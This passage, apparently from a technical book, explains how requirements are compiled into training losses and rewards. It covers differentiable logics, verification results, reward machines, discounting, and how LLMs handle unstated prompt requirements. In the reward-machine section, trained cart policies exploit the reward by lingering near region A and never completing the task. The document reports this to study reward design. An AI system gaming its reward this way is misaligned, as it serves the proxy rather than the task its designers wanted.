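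QLL translates "if A then B" as [B] − [A], which counts as true when B is at least as true as A. Suppose the load is 250, under the limit of 500 (a distance of −0.5), and the latency is 190 ms (−0.05). Both conditions hold, so the implication is true in ordinary logic. In QLL it is −0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45, which counts as false because the latency is below its limit by a smaller margin than the load is. An owner who wants the ordinary meaning has to write "not A, or B", which comes out as true. Both translations are exact, but the person writing the specification needs to know which meaning of "if" the language uses.

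### Shadow-lifting

Suppose a design takes 300 ms and has an accuracy of 0.90, so its distances are 0.5 and 0.05. Under the exact maximum, better accuracy earns nothing until the latency has fallen to 210 ms. An optimiser that tries a change which improves accuracy sees no benefit and may discard it. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem, since the worst condition hides progress on the others. A rule for "and" is *shadow-lifting* if improving one condition also improves the combined score. They require this where all M conditions have the same non-zero score ρ (in their notation, higher is truer):

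$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \rho_i}(\rho,\dots,\rho)>0\quad\text{for every condition } i$$

Here S is the combined score and ρᵢ the score of condition i.

Logicians expect two other properties from "and". It should be idempotent, meaning that "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative, meaning that it doesn't matter how the writer groups three or more conditions. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that no rule can have all three properties. They made the point in a brief remark, which later papers call a no-go theorem, and the argument takes only a few lines:

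1. Suppose three conditions miss their limits by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09. If "and" is associative, the first two can be combined first. If it is also idempotent, they become a single 0.10, which leaves 0.10 and 0.09.
2. Improve the second condition to 0.09, so that the distances are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09. Combining the last two gives 0.09, which again leaves 0.10 and 0.09.
3. The result has not changed although one condition has improved, so the rule is not shadow-lifting.

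The table shows what each logic lacks. Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule is usually called STL, after signal temporal logic, the language for timed requirements that they designed it for.

| Logic | Rule for "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Gödel | Minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager (two other fuzzy logics) | Sums cut off at 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Product | Product | No | Yes | Yes |
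| DL2 | Sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL | Weighted average favouring the worst condition | Yes | No | Yes |
| QLL | Smooth maximum | No, but within (ln 2)/p | Yes | Yes |

Without idempotence, a repeated requirement counts more than once. Real documents often contain duplicates, as the dressing robot's requirements did. If the accuracy limit appears in two of the owner's documents, DL2 doubles that limit's loss and slope. In the first worked example, the same duplicate would raise accuracy's share of the slope from 82% to 90% under QLL.

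Without associativity, the way conditions are grouped affects their priorities. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that when M conditions are equally far from their limits, a smooth rule of their kind gives each of them 1/M of the slope. Latency, accuracy and cost therefore get a third each when listed together. If the writer instead brackets accuracy and cost together and joins that group to latency, latency gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

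STL's rule can also lower the combined score when one condition improves. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any rule with all of their desirable properties must do this. With the setting used in their experiments and one condition held at a score of −1, the combined score rises from −1 to −0.92 as the other condition improves from −1 to −0.6. The combined score then falls back to almost −1 as that condition improves further, to 2. An optimiser following the slope over this second range would make that condition worse. Flinkow and colleagues describe shadow-lifting as requiring the combined score to rise whenever a condition improves. This is stronger than the original definition, and STL's rule would not meet it.

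The original evidence that shadow-lifting helps is mixed. Varnai and Dimarogonas simulated a robot that had to keep visiting two regions, and ran the learning algorithm 25 times with each rule. In successful runs, the algorithm satisfied the task 20–25% sooner with their rule than with the minimum. Without guidance towards the right route, however, it succeeded in only 60% of runs with their rule, compared with 84% with the minimum. In the other runs, it settled on a route the robot was too slow to follow. With a little guidance, it succeeded in every run with both rules.

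### Checking the rules by machine

It is easy to make mistakes in these definitions, and each mistake affects every loss that software derives from them. Slusarz and colleagues, for instance, list product logic among those in which "and" never falls below its lowest input, but "and" in product logic multiplies its inputs, so 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Affeldt and colleagues therefore defined the logics in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved which properties each one has.

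The work exposed errors in an earlier paper by the same researchers. They had rescaled comparisons to fit between 0 and 1 without writing out a proof, because the rescaling seemed obviously right, but it was wrong. They also found that the published proof of STL's shadow-lifting omitted some cases and a calculus rule it relied on, and they supplied the missing parts.

Affeldt and colleagues judge product logic and DL2 the most promising for combining good algebraic properties, useful gradients and a proper proof system, but neither did well in the experiments below. Machine-checked proofs can establish a logic's properties, but only experiments can show whether those properties help in training.

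### Training for the worst nearby input

Many requirements for neural networks, such as the stability of an image classifier under small changes to the pixels, cover a whole range of inputs. Training then has two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{pred}}\big(\hat y,f_\theta(\hat x)\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert\le\varepsilon}[\varphi]\big(\hat y,f_\theta(x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the label ŷ of a training image x̂. For the second, an inner search changes each pixel by at most ε to find the version x of the image that most violates the formula φ. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce both terms. Flinkow and colleagues set the weight λ so that the logical term has half as much influence on training as the ordinary one.

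The inner search also needs a slope to follow, even where the formula already holds. If a network classifies an image correctly, DL2's loss is 0 at that image and at every nearby point the network also classifies correctly, so the search has no direction to follow and may miss a violation slightly further away. QLL's loss keeps rising as the margin shrinks, so the search can follow it towards the violation.

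### One specification for training and proof

A team that trains a network to satisfy a property usually wants to prove afterwards that it does. If one person writes the loss and another writes the query for the proof tool, the two can easily express different properties. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, is meant to prevent this. According to *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026), the user writes one specification, and Vehicle compiles it into a loss function for training, queries for a neural network verifier, and code for a proof assistant like Rocq.

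The digit recognition example first declares the network, the images with their labels, and the permitted change ε. It then states in a few lines that, for every perturbation within ε that leaves a valid image, the network must rate the original label at least as high as any other. Vehicle checks the types, so it can reject a specification that compares an image with a label. It then translates "for every perturbation" into the inner search for training and into a question about all perturbations at once for the verifier.

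Vehicle takes the differentiable logic as an input. The QLL rules are about twenty lines long, and a user could replace them without changing the property. This is convenient, but it means the specification alone does not determine the loss. Two teams can use the same Vehicle file with different logics or hardness values and train networks that behave differently.

The owner of the search service could use Vehicle to require, for example, that the network that ranks pages never changes its top result after a tiny change in the numbers representing a query. Vehicle cannot be used to verify the 200 ms limit, because response times depend on servers and traffic, which the verifier does not model.

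### Attack tests and proofs

In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with six other logics on three collections of images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST of clothes and shoes, each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The third collection has only 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. The properties had to hold for every permitted alteration of an image:

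| Property | Images | Requirement |
|--|--|--|
| Strong classification robustness | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | The right class scores above a fixed threshold |
| Classification robustness | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | The right class has the highest score |
| Clothing/footwear | Fashion-MNIST | For a garment, the right class scores at least as high as every kind of shoe, and vice versa |
| Not-both | Dice | The network never reports two opposite faces |
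| Exactly-one | Dice | The network reports exactly one of each pair of opposite faces |

They trained each network five times from different random starting points (seeds), without tuning the settings for any particular logic. The networks were very small, because proofs about larger ones take too long.

They then tested the properties in two ways. The first was an attack test, which searches for an altered image that breaks the property. Its score is the share of images for which it finds none. A failed search doesn't prove that the property holds, since a better search might find a counterexample. The second test used a verifier called Marabou, which covers every permitted alteration. For each image, it proves the property, finds a counterexample, or times out after 30 seconds without a result.

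The next table gives the results for classification robustness on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results are mean percentages over the five seeds, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Training | Accuracy | Resisted attack using its own loss | Resisted attack using QLL's loss | Verified | Undecided |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| No logic | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
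| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

Gödel logic did best by far on the first attack test, but Marabou could not verify the networks trained with it on any image, and found counterexamples for more than 99% of the images. The attack missed these violations because its loss was also built from Gödel logic and had the same flat regions that had hampered the search during training. An attack using QLL's loss found them. A team that relies on attack tests should therefore run at least one with a loss that was not used in training.

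QLL's networks did about equally well under both attacks, and Marabou verified 46.0% of their cases. The share that actually satisfies the property is higher, because 30.0% were undecided, but it can't be much above the 68% that resisted attack. Results varied widely between seeds. DL2's spread is twice its average, roughly what would result if Marabou verified about half the images in one of the five runs and almost none in the others. QLL's lead over DL2 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but five runs are too few to estimate its size precisely. QLL's networks were 1.5 points less accurate than those trained without logic.

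For the other properties, the table gives the percentage of images verified, with the hardness of QLL and the similar setting in STL both at 5:

| Property | No logic | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
| Clothing/footwear | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
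| Not-both, dice | 12.4 | 13.5 | 73.5 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
| Exactly-one, dice | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

The dice results are weak. On the exactly-one property, QLL's lead over training without logic is smaller than its standard deviation, and the test set has only 68 images. On the not-both property, STL did about as well as QLL, which contradicts the paper's claim that QLL "consistently performs better than any other differentiable logic". Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic gave exactly the same accuracy and verified share on this property as training without logic, which suggests that their losses had no usable slope.

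The first row helps explain where the gains come from. Strong classification robustness is a single comparison with no "and", so STL and QLL have the same loss. DL2's loss differs only in that it stops at zero once the condition holds. This difference took the verified share from 24.2% to 93.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. Shadow-lifting cannot explain the change, because the property has only one condition.

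The rule for "and" seems to matter when a property has several conditions, because QLL clearly beat STL on clothing/footwear. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that QLL benefits from approaching the exact maximum, but the results across hardness settings don't support this. On clothing/footwear, the softest setting, p = 1, had the highest verified rate, 97.4%, against 88.0% at p = 10, but also the lowest accuracy, 84.4%, compared with 87.4% without logic. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain QLL's results and that such small experiments do not represent real applications.

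### What a loss value means

DL2 guarantees that its loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. Under this guarantee, a positive loss means only that the formula is false. Capucci and colleagues object that in practice the loss never reaches exactly zero, and that the guarantee doesn't explain why reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 should bring a network closer to satisfying the formula.

Their adequacy theorem gives a meaning to every value. In QLL a proof has a numerical strength instead of being simply valid or invalid, and the *provability* of a formula is the greatest strength that its proofs can reach. The starting assumptions are the network's outputs for one particular input, together with the right label. The theorem then states that

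$$e^{-[\varphi]_p}=\text{provability of }\varphi$$

A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, and provability falls as the loss rises. The search service's first design has a loss of 0.09, which gives a provability of 0.91. Capucci and colleagues also define the left-hand side as the degree to which the network satisfies φ. The theorem shows that a number computed from a loss matches one computed independently from the rules of proof.

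The theorem does not remove the false alarm. When both conditions hold with distances of −0.05, the provability at a hardness of 5 is 0.92, below the value of 1 for a condition that just meets its limit. At infinite hardness, where the smooth maximum becomes the exact one, the provability is 1.05, and a value of 1 or more means that the formula holds in the ordinary sense. The theorem covers every hardness, so a team can train at a finite hardness and check at infinite hardness.

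The theorem applies only to propositional specifications, which combine a finite number of statements with words like "and" and "or". "For every altered image" covers infinitely many images, so the theorem applies to each image separately but not to the claim about all of them. Capucci and colleagues hope to extend QLL with a soft version of "for every", based on averaging over a range.

There is also no theorem yet for predicting from the loss on test data how many images will pass verification. Flinkow and colleagues would value one because verification is slow. Their training runs took less than four days of computing, while verification took almost nine.

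## Requirements about behaviour over time: margins and rewards

The image properties in the last section concern one input at a time, but "every query gets a reply within 200 ms" covers the service's behaviour for as long as it runs. Engineers often train systems for such requirements with reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the total reward large, so a reward is a loss with the sign reversed.

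### The satisfaction margin

Formulas in signal temporal logic compare measured quantities with thresholds. Each formula has a satisfaction margin, a number that is positive when the behaviour meets the formula and negative when it breaks it. (The last section used the opposite signs, because it needed a loss.) Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use the standard definition, which builds the margin ρ of a formula at time t from the margins of its parts:

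$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(x\le c,\,t)&=c-x_t\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t)&=-\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t)&=\min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t)&=\max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

"Always" (G) works like a long "and" over all the moments in a time window, and "eventually" (F) like a long "or". For five requests under "always within 200 ms", the calculation is:

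| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Response time (ms) | 90 | 120 | 60 | 150 | 230 |
| Distance to the limit | 110 | 80 | 140 | 50 | −30 |
| Lowest distance so far | 110 | 80 | 80 | 50 | −30 |

The margin is −30, and only the slowest request determines it. Cutting that request to 195 ms would raise the margin to 5, but cutting the other four to 10 ms each would leave it at −30. This is the shadowing problem again, and the smooth minimum from the last section eases it with the same loss of accuracy.

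The margin is in milliseconds only because the formula compares a response time with 200. Suppose the owner instead writes G(query → F≤200 reply), where `reply` is 1 when a reply arrives and −1 otherwise. A reply after 201 ms and no reply at all then both give a margin of −1. Researchers have defined other margins that measure timing errors, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) note in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

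### Why the margin makes a poor reward

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the current situation and the action, but the margin depends on the whole history. If a sixth request takes 100 ms, the margin in the example stays at −30, whereas it would be 50 if the fifth request had also taken 100 ms. The same action in the same situation gets a different score depending on what happened earlier, and Bozkurt and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable or stop it from converging.

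The margin is also unknown until the end. After four requests it can be at most 50, but it could still fall to any lower value. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues point out that when a formula covers a whole training episode, the values available during the episode indicate little about the outcome. They therefore calculate an interval that must contain the final margin.

For this formula, remembering one number, the lowest distance so far, would be enough. If each step's reward is the change in that number, the five rewards are 110, −30, 0, −30 and −80, which add up to −30. Formulas with nested operators need more memory. Earlier methods either gave the system a record of its recent states, which becomes unmanageable for long time windows, or accepted only part of the language.

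Maximising the average margin can also favour a policy that breaks the requirement more often. Suppose one policy ends every episode with a margin of 5 ms, while another gets 150 ms in 60% of episodes and −50 ms in the rest. The second has the higher average, 70 ms, but breaks the requirement in 40% of episodes. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and treat the size of the margin as a secondary aim.

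Training on the margin also does not guarantee that the policy will satisfy the formula. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that training may converge to a poor solution, and that a policy that succeeds in training may fail from a starting point not included in training. Their method derives limits from the formula and enforces them during training and in use. It needs a model of how the system moves, and it accepts only formulas without "or", "until" or nested time operators. This excludes the search requirement, which nests "within 200 ms" inside "always".

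### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a diagram with a few states that moves from one to another when certain events happen and pays a reward on each move. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. In general form, the task is "visit A, then B, never C":

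| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|--|--|--|--|
| Start | Robot reaches A | A visited | 0 |
| Start | Robot reaches C | Failed (episode ends) | 0 |
| Start | Anything else | Start | 0 |
| A visited | Robot reaches B | Done (episode ends) | 1 |
| A visited | Robot reaches C | Failed (episode ends) | 0 |
| A visited | Anything else | A visited | 0 |

Stepping onto B earns a reward of 1 only if the robot has already visited A. The reward therefore depends on both the robot's position and the machine's state, and standard methods work again if the policy takes both as input. On a 10 × 10 grid, the 100 positions and the machine's two unfinished states give 200 combinations. If the policy instead had to take the robot's whole path as input, there would be about a trillion possible paths of 20 moves.

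Since somebody has to program the reward anyway, Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide its structure from the learning program. In one of their methods, the program also learns from what each real step would have earned in the reward machine's other states. For example, a robot that walks onto B before visiting A earns nothing, but the program still learns that the same move would have earned 1 after A.

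The designer still has to choose the rewards. In the table, stepping on C earns the same reward as wandering forever. If the owner thinks stepping on C is worse, its reward must be negative, but "never C" doesn't specify a value. The machine also stops at B, so visiting C afterwards doesn't change the reward.

A machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit, so it could not check, for example, that a service has never sent more replies than it received queries. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) removes this restriction by building the machine from a more powerful language. Ordinary machines also give fixed rewards, so they cannot represent rewards that vary at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses this second limitation.

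### Adding deadlines

An ordinary reward machine has no clock. Bozkurt and colleagues add clocks by translating a signal temporal logic formula into a machine that keeps a list of open deadlines. The machine assigns each deadline a share of the reward. It withholds that share while the deadline is open, gives it from then on if the system meets the deadline, and never gives it otherwise. It treats a comparison as partly true when the value is close to the threshold, so policies with a larger margin receive more reward.

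They tested this in five simulated environments, from a cart balancing a pole to a robotic hand. In each, one horizontal position had to go above 3 and later below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. The full version of the task also required the system to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of entering either target region. For comparison, they trained other policies with the margin as the reward. These policies either took the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as input or used a recurrent network that learns what past information to keep.

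Without the deadline, policies trained with the machine quickly reached full satisfaction and beat the alternatives in four of the five environments. With the deadline, the alternatives did much worse, but the machine's policies still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all test episodes. The machine changed both the memory and the reward, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Partial truth near the thresholds made little difference to how often policies succeeded, though it generally gave them larger margins.

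The list held at most 50 deadlines, and the machine treated any further deadline as a failure. A search service that receives 500 queries per second could have 100 waiting at once under a 200 ms limit, so it would need a longer list.

### Rewards that lead a system astray

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues instead design a small reward machine by hand and use signal temporal logic only to define the events that change its state. In one task, a system had to pick up a key and then open a door. A reward of 1 would mean instant success, and 0 meant failure. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average reward over five runs was 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 with ordinary training. The standard deviation for ordinary training was 0.44, which is what one success and four failures would produce. On a 7 × 7 grid, the two methods did equally well.

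Their second task had a trap in it. A cart had to move to region A on its left and then to region B on its right, keeping a pole upright throughout. The machine paid 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some trained policies went to A and stayed on the left, collecting 2 per step for a total of about 800, because moving on risked dropping the pole. The researchers described this behaviour in a formula:

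$$\varphi_{\text{stuck}}=F_{[100,200]}\,G_{[0,300]}\,(x<0)$$

It holds if, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200, the cart stays on the left for 300 steps. A second machine ended the episode whenever this happened. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000, which means they completed the task. The logic made the trap easy to describe, but somebody had to notice it first. The requirement was "A, then B", with no reward for waiting between the two.

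### Tubes

A third approach removes the history from the reward before training starts. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first compute a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any path that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward for being at position x is

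$$k\,\big(r(t)-\lVert x-c(t)\rVert\big)$$

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest at the centre. It depends only on the position and the time, so the policy needs a clock but no record of the past.

One task required a small wheeled robot to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds and reach another between 33 and 35 seconds while avoiding obstacles. Computing the tube took about a minute and training about an hour. In another task, a cart had to swing a pole upright within 5 seconds, then visit two places at set times while keeping the pole within 15° of vertical. A simulated spacecraft had to pass through either of two regions and then reach a third. The trained policy stayed within the limit on its motors, but an earlier controller calculated directly from the tube exceeded it.

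The cart briefly left its tube during one of the timed visits. Jagabathula and colleagues present its recovery as an advantage, because some analytical controllers fail completely after such an exit, but they acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision and that their method gives no hard guarantee. The reward permits such exits because training sums it over time, whereas the formula takes the minimum. With k = 1, a path that spends nine steps 0.2 inside the edge and one step 1.0 outside earns 0.8, while a path that spends all ten steps 0.05 inside earns only 0.5.

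A tube also fixes in advance where the system should be at each moment, which suits a robot with a timetable better than a search service, where queries arrive whenever users send them.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward expresses

Reward machines add memory, which some tasks require. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths a system might take. For each, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

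For example, suppose the search service may sort results by date or by relevance, but must use the same order on the first and second pages. Let the reward on the first page be a for date order and b for relevance order, and on the second page c and d respectively. The consistent policies earn a + c and b + d, and the inconsistent ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two consistent policies cannot both earn more than both inconsistent ones.

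The problem disappears if the state on page two records which order page one used, because the reward can then be 1 for a match. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this point in reply and notes that later work by Abel and others resolved one of the counterexamples by constructing a richer state. Another counterexample requires one policy to rank above a second that differs only in a situation neither reaches. No reward can separate the two, but they behave identically.

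Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm efficiently finds a reward or reports that none exists, but it requires an exact description of the environment. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

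*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on risk, and modal tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does. The synthesis condition from an earlier section is modal because it requires that the surroundings remain able to fulfil the assumptions.

### Requirements without an end

Even a requirement stated exactly may be impossible to learn with a guarantee. Under the usual guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After a number of trials fixed in advance, the learned policy must be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this is possible for a temporal logic formula only if some fixed number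 of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds, which rules out "eventually" and "always" without a deadline.

Their argument uses two environments that look the same. Imagine a robot that must eventually leave a room with two buttons. Most presses do nothing. With a small probability p, one button opens the door and the other locks it for good, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Always pressing the right button leads out with certainty, and always pressing the wrong one never does. Someone can reset the room during training, but if none of N practice presses has any effect, the robot can only guess. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it needs at least

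$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For δ = 0.05, that is 22 presses if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since nobody knows p, no number is safely large enough. "Never lock the door", an "always" requirement, fails in the same room for the same reason.

The theorem means that nobody can tell in advance how much training is enough without knowing something about the environment, although training for such requirements may still work in practice. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, recover the guarantee for users who know roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. This estimate is a domain assumption in the sense of the first section, and the guarantee fails if it is wrong. Knowing only the smallest probability in the environment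 may not help much. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, their general formula gives an upper bound on the settling time of about 740 billion steps.

A deadline restores the guarantee without such knowledge. If the robot must leave within 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong button makes almost no difference to the chance of success. If p is 0.1, a few dozen practice presses will usually show which button is which. But the requirement no longer covers anything after the deadline, so "don't lock the door in the first 100 presses" permits a policy that locks it on the 101st. The search formula already has a 200 ms deadline for each reply, but the "always" around it has no end, so the owner would have to add a period, such as one day.

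Discounting acts as a gradual deadline by multiplying a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 459 steps away for less than 1%. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which events cannot change its value by more than that tolerance. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, as does a version of temporal logic in which each operator expires at a random time. If an operator has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, a system that is certain to crash at step 101 still satisfies "always safe" with a probability of about 63%.

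Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose a robot has two routes for the task "A, then B, never C". The short one takes 10 steps and has a 10% risk of hitting C, and the long one takes 30 steps and is safe.

| Discount factor | Short route | Long route | Better |
|--|--|--|--|
| None (γ = 1) | 0.90 | 1.00 | Long |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.97 | Long |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.74 | Short |

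At γ = 0.99, saving 20 steps counts for more than avoiding a 10% risk of breaking the requirement, even though "A, then B, never C" includes no condition on speed. A γ closer to 1 reduces this distortion, but training then has to take more future steps into account, 4,603 at γ = 0.999 compared with 459 at γ = 0.99.

Bozkurt and colleagues' theory uses two discount factors, so that waiting reduces the reward very little while the system has yet to meet the requirement. In their experiments, they used the training software's default of 0.99 throughout, for simplicity. If the search service made a decision every millisecond, a late reply one second from now would count only about 0.004% as much as a late reply now. An owner who reads "for one day" in a requirement can object that a day is too short, but is unlikely to notice that a default setting also determines how much later behaviour counts.

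## Leaving the translation to software

If a user doesn't choose a discount factor, the software uses a default. Software can also do most of the translation. The owner then writes a short description, and someone or something else decides whatever it leaves out.

| What the owner writes | What the software produces | Who settles the rest |
|--|--|--|
| The names and types of the inputs and outputs | A trained model | The tool's developers, through default settings |
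| A task in English and a metric | A prompt for a language model | Whoever wrote the metric, and the language model where the metric is silent |
| A requirement in English | A formula or contract | The language model that translates it |
| Criteria or a description in English | Grades, or a small trained function | The language model that grades or supplies examples |

### Tools that choose the loss

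Molino and Ré (2021), in *Declarative Machine Learning Systems*, describe two tools they developed: Overton, which Apple uses internally, and Ludwig, which is open source. The user declares what goes in and what should come out, and the tool builds and trains a suitable model. Ludwig's documentation makes only those two declarations compulsory. To predict how long a query will take, the owner of the search service could write:

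`input_features: [{name: query, type: text}]`
`output_features: [{name: milliseconds, type: number}]`

These lines don't set a loss, so the model would use the default given in Ludwig's *Number Features*, squared error, and learn to predict the mean. The owner can switch to the median by adding `loss: {type: mean_absolute_error}` to the output. The page lists six losses for numbers, but none targets the 95th percentile, so an owner who cares about slow queries cannot get that prediction by changing this setting.

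Other defaults matter too. Suppose one input is the time the user's previous query took, and the log has a blank where that query never finished. Ludwig fills blanks with 0, so failed queries would appear to be the fastest. When a model has several outputs, training minimises a weighted sum of their losses, as Ludwig's *Output Features* explains, and each weight is 1 unless the user changes it. Ludwig also rescales numbers by their standard deviation. If that is 200 ms for response time and five percentage points for quality, an error of 200 ms counts as much as an error of five points, although nobody chose that trade-off. Ludwig's *Loss Functions* describes focal loss, which concentrates on hard examples, as the standard choice for classes as rare as late replies, but the user has to specify it.

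Molino and Ré compare these tools to SQL, where an index changes only how quickly the database finds the answer. The comparison fails for the loss, because changing the loss changes the answer. They argue for defaults because a machine-learning project involves too many decisions for the few people qualified to make them, and because mistakes compound. They report that Overton cut errors by 40–82% in search and question-answering applications at Apple. Overton's users also spent their time improving the training data, so the defaults probably don't account for all of the improvement. At least a default is the same for everyone, and an owner can look it up in the documentation and override it.

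### What a prompt leaves to the model

No such list of defaults exists for a language model that gets its instructions in English. *What Prompts Don't Say* measured what models do with requirements that a prompt omits, using three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers used 20 plausible requirements drawn from published prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of models' mistakes, all of which at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without being asked.

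Leaving a requirement out lowered the model's accuracy on it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 93.1. The models reliably met 41.1% of unstated requirements overall, but the rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather when it matters. They met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' own prompts without being told, so developers were often spelling out what the model would have done anyway.

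The guesses were unstable. Accuracy on an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated ones. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them. Without the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones.

Model updates also reduced accuracy more on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no test for it.

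Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating everything. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller open model. Some requirements conflict. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. Accuracy also fell on requirements with no obvious conflict, including by 81.3 points for GPT-4o on "use analogies and examples".

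Crowding therefore lowered scores by 14 to 19 points, less than the average drop from leaving a requirement out. Deleting requirements at random would make the results worse, and deletion helps only when the model meets the deleted requirements anyway. The pattern held in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where the models met only 25.1% of unstated requirements. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones can probably handle longer lists.

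A developer also has to discover that a requirement is missing. If it applies to a share r of inputs, the model breaks it in a share v of those, and the developer notices a share d of the failures, then the earlier calculation for test requests gives the number of outputs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one:

$$N=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-r\,v\,d)}$$

If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model breaks it half the time, and the developer notices every failure, N is 29. If the requirement applies to only 2% of inputs, N is 299, and the developer would have to read another 299 after each update.

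### Searching for a better prompt

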